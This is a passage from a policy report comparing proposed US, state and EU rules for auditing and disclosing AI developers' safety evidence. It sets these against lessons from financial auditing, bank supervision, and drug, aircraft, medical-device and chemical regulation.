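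Trahan's version would make developers disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models largely without people, and have it audited. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that it would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would fill the largest gap in the bill as introduced, but Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

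President Trump could veto it. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's state bill on safety plans and incident reports, and in March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Democrats' majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the new version would probably need Republican support or the president's consent.

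Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a more radical alternative, the National AI Charter Act. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. The government would then have its own test results and depend less on what companies report, but it would need far more expert staff than the FRONTIER Act would require.

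### California's recommendations

California may act before Congress does. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which convened four experts, including Hadfield, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

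Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. His announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. California law currently requires neither. Checks during training would also cover unreleased models, including any that a company might never release.

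According to CalMatters, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The experts also suggest that California consider choosing each company's auditor. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

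The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention mandatory verification in the same statement. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

A verification mandate would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because outside auditing is one of the three subjects that the bill bars states from regulating. Under Trahan's federal floor, California could keep the mandate if it were more protective than the federal rule.

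### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

A hypothetical case shows how much a developer's duties depend on which law applies. A very large developer has a new model that only its employees use, mainly to write code. On 10 January, staff find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without help, which crosses the cyber-risk threshold in the company's own framework. Managers restrict the model to 200 employees, who continue to use it. Nobody has been harmed, and the company does not plan to release the model.

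This example assumes that each law is fully in force and considers each separately, since the federal bill might displace the Illinois Act. The company sent its last quarterly summary on 31 December. Under the federal bill, its IVO also filed a favourable report that day. Under the Illinois Act, its auditor finishes the audit each November.

| Who learns of it | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced | EU rules |
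|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor or IVO | Can read the full test records at the next yearly audit | Can read the records and question staff as soon as it asks | No outside reviewer required while the model stays internal |
| Regulator | A summary by 31 March | A summary by 31 March; the IVO's full report by 30 June, or earlier if it withdraws its favourable finding | Perhaps only that the model exists |
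| Public | Possibly a passage in the redacted audit report, in December | Possibly a passage in the redacted IVO report, by 30 July | Nothing required |

In Illinois, crossing the threshold is not an incident, so the 72-hour rule does not apply. The state agency learns only what the company chooses to put in its summary, which might be one sentence about "enhanced cyber capabilities" and new access controls. California and New York would receive similar summaries. In the autumn, the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework for that threshold. If the company promised only "appropriate measures", the restriction to 200 employees is probably enough.

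Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has no express duty to tell its IVO about the result, so much depends on how closely the IVO watches. Suppose the IVO reads the test logs on 20 January and concludes on 1 February that its December finding no longer holds. The IVO must send its reasons to the company and the Under Secretary by 8 February. The company then has until 15 February to propose corrections, and the IVO has until 22 February to judge them. The Under Secretary must receive the company's response and the IVO's opinion by 1 March. The bill does not require anyone to publish this supplemental report.

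If the IVO also found an imminent catastrophic risk on 1 February, the Secretary of Commerce would know by 4 February and could suspend the model's use. If the IVO instead decided that the new restrictions were adequate, its December finding would stand, and the Under Secretary would wait until June for the details. A smaller developer, in the bill's middle tier, would have no IVO, and officials would learn little more than they would in Illinois.

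The EU may learn the least, even though its legal powers are the strongest. The company's early notice to the European Commission about the model need not contain the result of a later cyber test. If officials demanded the test records, the company could reply that the AI Act does not cover a model used only for internal development. If the company changed its mind and put the model on the EU market in September, and it had signed the Code of Practice, it would have to send the AI Office a Model Report with the test results by then, about eight months after staff first saw them.

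An employee might tell officials sooner, and the Illinois Act protects some employees who do. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, although the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers among the main features of the June draft. The Illinois protection would probably survive, because whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects on which the bill preempts state law.

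## What does financial auditing show about opening company files to outsiders?

US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to open their books to an independent auditor since the 1930s. Financial auditing is the longest-running test of the idea behind the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, that an outsider can read private files and publish a conclusion that other people rely on. Its record is mixed. Auditors have missed large frauds, and Congress waited almost seventy years to require inspections of auditors.

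### How a company audit works

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and every line is a claim. If they report $400 million in cash, they are claiming that the money exists, that it belongs to the company and that the figure was right on the last day of the year. Shared accounting rules define what counts as cash, revenue or debt.

The auditor tests these claims against internal records and outside evidence. It can ask the bank to confirm the balance, match a sample of invoices to contracts and payments, and count the goods in a warehouse. Auditing standards govern this work. The auditor looks for "material" misstatements, those large enough to matter to an investor, and doesn't check every transaction. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the aim as "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement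 from error or fraud.

The public sees the accounts and the auditor's opinion, while the contracts, the payroll and the auditor's own notes stay private. An auditor that objects to part of the accounts gives a qualified opinion, and one that finds them misleading as a whole gives an adverse opinion. If the auditor can't get enough evidence, it declines to give an opinion.

### From conscience to Enron

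After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies offering securities to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require audited annual reports from companies whose shares already traded. Companies chose and paid the private firms that did the audits. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of accountants, who audited him, and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

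Detailed auditing standards came after audits became mandatory. In 1938, investigators found that managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of inventory and unpaid customer bills. The auditors had neither counted the inventory nor written to the supposed customers, because normal practice didn't require it. The profession made both checks standard the following year. This history weakens the industry objection that Illinois acted before AI auditors had agreed on their methods. But learning from failures is more dangerous in AI, where a comparable failure could kill people rather than only lose investors money.

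Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, which is close to the "employee-like access" that AI developers now promise. When one of Andersen's own specialists objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron work. Andersen had all the access it needed, but it risked losing Enron's fees if it challenged the company's accounting.

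Staff at Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents as a federal investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Later that month, the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted billions of dollars of false accounting that its internal auditors had uncovered. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, long after the firm had lost its clients and collapsed.

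### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month. According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, this ended more than fifty years of self-regulation by the auditing profession. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit.

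An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audits. It also can't help a client develop internal controls that it will later check, according to Rehmann's *Understanding internal control audits and their impact on smaller public companies*. Smaller companies have objected because they must pay someone else for that help. A similar rule for AI would stop an organisation from designing a developer's safety tests and then auditing them. It would also reduce the number of possible auditors in a field with few specialists.

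Section 404 of the Act covers internal controls, the routines meant to catch mistakes and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Under section 404(a), managers must assess these controls every year. Under section 404(b), the auditor of a larger company must also give its own opinion on them, called an attestation. The auditor tests whether each important control is well designed and whether staff follow it. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", one that could let a material misstatement through, managers cannot call the controls effective.

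Attestation is the part of financial auditing most like a compliance audit of an AI developer. In the invented virus-test case, the company might have a control that forbids release until staff have tested the final version with every tool. If a manager could waive that rule without anyone else's approval, an auditor could report a material weakness without deciding whether a score of 66 was dangerous or publishing any of the virus questions.

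### What attestation costs

GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from section 404(b) between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had also risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies had their controls tested early, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a regression that controlled for revenue and covered 96 of the companies, fees were 19% higher for companies that needed an attestation. GAO warns that these companies don't represent the whole market.

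Audits were more expensive in the first years. GAO cites a study in which audit fees rose more than 50% for companies that entered the system between 2004 and 2007, against about 8% for those already in it. The PCAOB replaced its original standard in 2007 to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. Early AI audits will probably also cost more than later ones, and someone will need the authority to drop tests that reveal little.

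Companies also spend money preparing for audits. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million. A developer that earns more than $500 million a year could afford a similar amount on top of the fee for an AAL-2 audit.

The burden is proportionally heavier for small companies, so Congress exempted many of them. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares need no attestation, and newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can go without one for up to five years. According to SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, the rate of material restatements, in which a company corrects a serious error in published accounts, was 4% a year for these newly listed companies and 1.5% for the largest companies. The missing attestation may not explain the difference, because other small exempt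 companies corrected their accounts about as often (2.5%) as mid-sized companies that needed an attestation (2.7%).

The Illinois Act exempts smaller developers in much the same way. The case for an exemption is weaker in AI because a small developer's model could hurt people with no connection to the company, whereas false accounts at a small company mainly hurt its investors and lenders.

### What auditors catch

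Auditors reveal only a small share of the frauds that become public. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credit auditors with exposing about a tenth of them and employees with about a sixth.

More recent studies of internal controls are somewhat more favourable to auditors. In a 2023 study that GAO describes, 34% of companies that later restated their accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised once the problem was public. In a 2017 study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 cases, or 28%.

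All of these studies start from failures, so they leave out errors that an auditor made the company fix before publication and frauds that managers never attempted because they expected someone to check. They therefore understate what audits achieve, by an unknown amount. They also don't count false alarms. GAO cites a report by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditing profession, that found no link between adverse findings on controls and later restatements. But the 2017 study found that such findings did predict the discovery of fraud within three years.

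For AI, the most useful finding may be the number of frauds that employees exposed. A law that pays for audits but doesn't protect the engineer in the virus-test case would leave out one of the better sources of information.

### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had given it clean audit opinions for about a decade.

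Wirecard's missing money was supposedly in Asian bank accounts controlled by a trustee. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard, and had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. EY replied that an elaborate fraud had deceived it. Confirming a bank balance is among the simplest checks in auditing, and accounting rules define cash clearly, but that clarity did not help when the evidence came from people who were lying.

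The same newspaper had published doubts about Wirecard since 2015. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against the company's shares and by filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Wirecard collapsed after KPMG, which it had hired for a special audit, reported that it could not verify much of the company's profit, and EY then refused to sign the 2019 accounts. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

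An AI auditor takes a similar risk if it accepts test logs that the developer has selected. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack reduced this risk by checking OpenAI's transcripts against a separate record. Illinois auditors can request materials, but the Act does not require them to look for evidence outside the developer's control. For many safety claims, such evidence may not exist unless the auditor itself runs the model.

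### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB is a private nonprofit that the SEC oversees. It registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. Its money comes mainly from a fee on public companies and brokers.

Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board visit audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. They choose a sample of each firm's audits and read the working papers. In the most serious type of finding, they conclude that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, although the accounts may still have been correct.

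AI regulators could copy this method because it does not require waiting for a disaster. An inspector reading the files of an IVO under the FRONTIER Act could see whether it had approved a model without testing the final version. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Investors appear to value such inspections. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors visited. *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* uses these differences to compare changes in market reactions at companies already under the regime with those at companies not yet under it. After oversight began, share prices responded significantly more strongly to unexpected earnings, as expected if investors found the figures more believable. The staggered start makes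 it less likely that a market-wide change explains the result. But the study measures what investors believed, and they could have been wrong about the quality of the audits.

### The PCAOB in 2026

Audit inspection results have recently improved at a rate that is hard to explain. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) tracks the share of inspected audits at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC that had the most serious type of finding.

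| Inspection year | Four firms together | EY |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The post puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been between 14% and 17%. The firms may have become much better, inspectors may have picked easier audits, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings that staff proposed. The author suspects lax oversight but concedes this is speculation. Firms can challenge a draft report in private, and the law keeps those exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't find out.

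The suspicion arises partly from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. In January the SEC (2026) appointed a chairman and three other members to the five-seat board. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had worked at EY for forty years before retiring in 2019.

The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, and the board expects its staff to fall from 864 to 817 by the end of the year (*Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). It has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board would close the office that represents investors. The board has also proposed dropping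 a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

Enforcement is changing too. The PCAOB must keep its investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant said in March that firms "slow roll" cases to delay the bad news. The SEC has no such restriction and is setting up its own group to pursue auditors (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026). In November the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units, including a Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026). Despite that unit's name, the board has authority over auditors of public companies and brokers, not over reviewers of AI models.

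In May the SEC also proposed to exempt many more companies from section 404(b). About 81% of reporting companies would then need no attestation, though they represent only about 6.5% of the market's publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary and that the proposal would make it the permanent norm. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final versions of several SEC proposals in early 2027, but doubts that they will all outlast the current administration.

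Officials can therefore weaken an audit system considerably without changing the statute. The FRONTIER Act could be weakened the same way, because its Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage. Even after the cuts, the PCAOB has about twenty times as many staff as the 40 people who work on safety at the EU's AI Office. The PCAOB oversees far more firms, but the difference gives some idea of how many staff inspection requires.

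### Where the comparison breaks down

Accountants who read the same genuine bank letter will agree on how much cash a company has, whereas biologists may disagree about what a score of 66 means for real weapons. Accounting also involves judgement, for instance about what a patent is worth, but auditors can rely on rules and cases accumulated over decades.

Most financial claims also concern the past. Auditors make some forecasts, such as whether customers will repay their loans or whether the company will survive another year, but events soon show whether they were right. GAO cites a study that counted 18,797 restatements in 25 years, which gives researchers many errors to learn from, but AI auditors have no such record.

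An audit opinion on a company's cash balance on 31 December does not go out of date, because that balance is fixed, whereas an AI model can change within days of its audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit finding should include its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, repeating other checks after a release or serious incident, and automatically monitoring the fastest-changing parts of a system.

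Financial audits and AI evaluations also differ in the demand for honest results. Investors lose money if accounts are false, and a company with credible accounts can raise money more cheaply. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who neither own shares in the developer nor buy its products. They cannot reward a careful company, which strengthens the case for a legal duty and a public body that sets the standard.

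The White House accord follows the outline of corporate auditing, including an internal team to test each company's controls. But as the National Law Review points out, it sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. In financial auditing, Congress had to impose both by law, and those laws did not prevent the Enron scandal.

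### Bank examiners

Bank supervision handles future risk differently from financial auditing. In the United States, government examiners read a bank's loan files, internal risk models and board papers, and question its staff. They judge whether the bank has sound management and enough capital and ready cash to survive future losses, and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. They can order changes before anything has gone wrong. Federal law lets a bank show examiners privileged documents without losing the privilege.

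The public sees formal enforcement orders and the bank's own financial reports, but not the regulator's rating or most of its criticisms. One reason is that news of a poor rating could make depositors withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. AI developers have no depositors, so the reasons for secrecy have to be misuse, theft and trade secrets. These are stronger reasons for hiding technical details than for hiding a regulator's overall judgement.

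An adequacy assessment of an AI developer is more like judging a bank's resilience than checking last year's accounts. Bank examiners don't have to reduce risk to a single agreed number, and they can keep asking questions as conditions change. But bank supervision takes a large specialist staff, and examiners can find a problem without getting it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the next month, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses in how the bank managed risk but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Depositors and investors learned of those warnings only after the bank failed.

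## What do drugs, aircraft and chemicals show about handing over safety data?

Regulators of drugs, aircraft, medical devices and chemicals all use company safety data, but they get it in different ways. The US drug regulator reads the company's studies itself, while the aviation regulator lets some of the manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. In Europe, makers of medical devices hire private certifiers. American makers of chemicals and consumer goods must report hazards they discover, often after the product is already on sale.

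### Drugs

In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous solvent without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Since 1962 companies have also had to show that the drug works and wait for the FDA's approval.

The FDA usually learns of a trial before anyone knows the result. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must send the agency its plan and wait 30 days before starting, and the agency can stop the trial if the risk to patients is too high. When the company applies for approval, it must submit full reports of its animal and human studies, including those that failed, and detailed records of every patient who died during a trial or left because of a side effect. FDA statisticians can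 redo the company's analysis, and inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials.

Antidepressant trials show what a duty to give regulators trial data can achieve. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. FDA reviewers had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Journals published only 14 of the 36 trials that reviewers had judged negative or questionable, and Turner's team thought 11 of those 14 articles gave the impression of a positive result. A doctor who relied on the journals would have believed that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

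This is strong evidence for a duty to submit bad results, because it compares what the regulator and the public learned about the same products. It also supports some scepticism about system cards, which developers write with at least as much freedom as the drug companies had. But although the FDA knew about the bad results, the journals were not corrected, and doctors went on reading them.

The power to withhold approval can protect people from a danger that nobody has identified yet. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the rules of the time, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not predict that the drug would cause birth defects, but she could hold up the application because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. She found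 the evidence too thin and kept asking for more. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but American officials recorded fewer than 20 cases, some of them from free samples.

The FDA keeps much of a company's file confidential. It normally doesn't confirm that a company has applied, and an employee who reveals a trade secret commits a crime. After approval, it publishes its own reviews with redactions. For decades it kept its refusal letters secret, so investors and patients learned about them from the companies. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), a team at the FDA, compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned the deaths. The FDA began publishing the letters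 in 2025. An AI regulator could publish its refusals and objections from the start, since these can usually omit the technical details that a rival or attacker would want.

The main drawback is the time review takes. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, nearly three times the interval between major AI releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. Companies also pay a fee of more than $4 million for each application that includes trial data, but they cannot choose their reviewer, so the FDA does not lose a client when it rejects an application.

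Drug trials are also large, formal and few, while an AI developer may run thousands of automated tests on a model that changes every week. No regulator could read a plan for each test. A law could require the developer to file a plan for its main tests before release and keep a log of the rest. In the hypothetical virus-test case, the plan would include a test of the final version of the model with its search tool, and officials would notice if the result never arrived.

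### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but it leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, act for the agency while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA gets the documents the certification plan requires, the company keeps nearly everything else, and the public sees little of either.

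Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Two official inquiries traced what the FAA had known. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes the other inquiry, by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

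| Year | What Boeing staff knew or decided | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the situation "catastrophic" | Apparently nothing; no rule required Boeing to share the result |
| 2013 | Staff chose to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | A brief presentation with few details |
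| 2016 | Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds | FAA test pilots knew; the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not |
| 2016 | A revised hazard assessment rated a pilot reaction of more than 10 seconds as catastrophic | Nothing; Boeing did not submit the assessment |
| 2016 | An authorised representative questioned how pilots would cope with repeated activation and bad sensor data | Nothing from that representative |

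Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, so the simulator result contradicted an assumption the safety case depended on. Boeing also withheld an analysis that rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was so unlikely. The company considered the analysis "an internal document only". The engineer's score of 66 in the virus-test case is also an awkward result that no rule requires anyone to hand over.

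The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the flight manual did not know about the extra power either. The agency relied on the manufacturer to point out significant changes, as Gates (2021) explained in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, and Boeing did not point out MCAS. The FAA was unlikely to ask for documents about a change it did not know about. Officials who enforce Article 91 of the EU's AI Act could have the same difficulty.

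The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as certification went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013 to all 91 by March 2017, according to The Columbian. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". The inspector general's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the arrangement did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. Brundage and colleagues warn against companies "checking their own homework", which describes the final stage of this certification fairly well.

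The FAA was partly at fault. Its test pilots knew about the more powerful software but its safety engineers did not, so even a full disclosure by Boeing might not have reached the engineers. House staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other design questions. Democrats wrote the House report, but the inspector general independently documented most of the same gaps.

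The same later audit concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded more generally that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. An auditor who checked only compliance could have passed the 737 MAX. The Illinois audit has the same limit, because most of the rules come from the developer's own framework.

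When the FAA recertified the aircraft in 2020, after the crashes, it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the job to Boeing, according to HSToday. That December, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can take over a safety-critical function without the pilot's command, and to explain how it might fail. Knowing violations carry a fine of up to $1 million.

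General fraud law already covered outright deception. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA group that decided on pilot training. But a jury acquitted the only employee tried, and a judge dismissed the case against Boeing in 2025 after a second settlement. Prosecutors had to show deceit, whereas a clear duty to submit the hazard assessment would have made the omission itself a violation.

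### Medical devices

European countries license private certifiers, called notified bodies, to examine medical devices before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. The certifier reads the technical file, inspects the factory's quality controls and must keep what it learns confidential. National regulators can demand the file but do not routinely read it before the device is sold.

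The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Before the inspectors arrived, employees hid the industrial silicone and prepared false records. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French regulator sent its own inspectors to the factory and discovered the fraud. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court later sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

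The certifier could have refused or withdrawn its approval, but it had no reason to because PIP controlled the evidence. The certifier never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records. A German patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP used the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the old rules, certifiers did not have to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records unless they had evidence of a problem.

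The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires an unannounced inspection at least once every five years, with tests on samples. A manufacturer must also declare whether another certifier has refused its application, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one. European and national officials now supervise the certifiers more closely, and expert panels advise on some of the riskiest implants. Europe had too few certifiers to carry out these reforms, which is partly why the EU decided in 2023 to give manufacturers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

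An AI developer could cheat as PIP did by giving the auditor a different model from the one it sells. The auditor could check by opening an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer, and comparing the two models' answers. That costs little, but it cannot expose a switch if only employees use the model. The auditor would then need surprise access to the company's systems, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-4, their highest level of assurance.

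### Chemicals and consumer goods

Two American laws require companies to report hazards without being asked. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "immediately" if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA usually allows 30 days. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act gives a company 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure may first spend about ten working days investigating.

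Congress treated secrecy differently in its chemical and consumer product laws. Companies generally cannot keep chemical health and safety studies confidential, apart from details such as how they make a substance. A report about a dangerous heater or toy usually stays secret until the company agrees to a remedy or the commission takes formal action. Neither approach would fit AI well, because an AI safety study may itself contain instructions for causing harm. Still, Congress has sometimes excluded health data from trade-secret protection, as it did in the chemical law. The leading precedent on this subject is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data.

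DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of workers who had been pregnant and learned that PFOA could pass from mother to fetus. It later found the chemical in local drinking water at levels above its own safety guideline. DuPont did not report these findings to the EPA at the time. In 2001 Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying, sent documents to the EPA that he had obtained through discovery in a lawsuit against DuPont.

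The EPA brought a case in 2004, and DuPont settled the following year for $16.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It paid a $10.25 million fine and spent the rest on environmental projects. The EPA called the fine its largest ever civil administrative penalty, but the whole settlement was about 0.06% of DuPont's sales that year. In 2012, a scientific panel set up under a separate settlement with residents reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

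The reporting duty failed for about twenty years because nobody outside DuPont knew that the company had anything to report. The duty did give the EPA a legal claim once the documents came out. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files and handed in reports they should have sent, and more than 100 companies submitted about 11,000. The response suggests that many other firms had ignored the duty or read it narrowly. A similar offer may help recover old evidence when an AI disclosure law first takes effect.

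Prosecutors have recently become tougher on concealment of consumer hazards. Two executives of a company that sold Gree dehumidifiers knew the machines could catch fire but waited months to tell the commission. In 2023 a jury convicted them of failing to report, and each later received more than three years in prison. Managers are more likely to worry about prison than about a fine their company pays.

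A comparable AI duty would apply before anyone was harmed. In the hypothetical case of the internal model that could break into well-defended networks, the company would have to report its 10 January discovery within days or weeks, rather than in the summary Illinois receives at the end of March. The duty would help less in the virus-test case. The manager who dismissed the score of 66 as one informal run could also argue that it did not "reasonably support" a conclusion of serious risk. A law could avoid this argument by requiring a report whenever any test crosses a warning level in the developer's own framework, but developers would then have a reason to set those levels high.

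### Audits of chemical plants

The EPA has twice ordered independent audits of chemical plants after accidents, but neither order had taken practical effect by late 2026. Plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances must follow the agency's Risk Management Program, which aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Operators can normally have their own staff check compliance.

The EPA first ordered the audits in January 2017, with compliance due in 2021. It repealed several major provisions in December 2019, including the audits, according to the Office of Management and Budget. It brought them back in 2024. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health professionals, explains that the 2024 version required plants with a reported accident to obtain an outside compliance audit and investigate the accident's root cause. The audit duty was due to begin in May 2027.

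The EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider its 2024 rule. Its February 2026 proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would either abolish the audits or limit them to plants with two accidents in five years. Under the second option, the EPA might later end the remaining audits too. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year. The 2024 rule stays in force until then.

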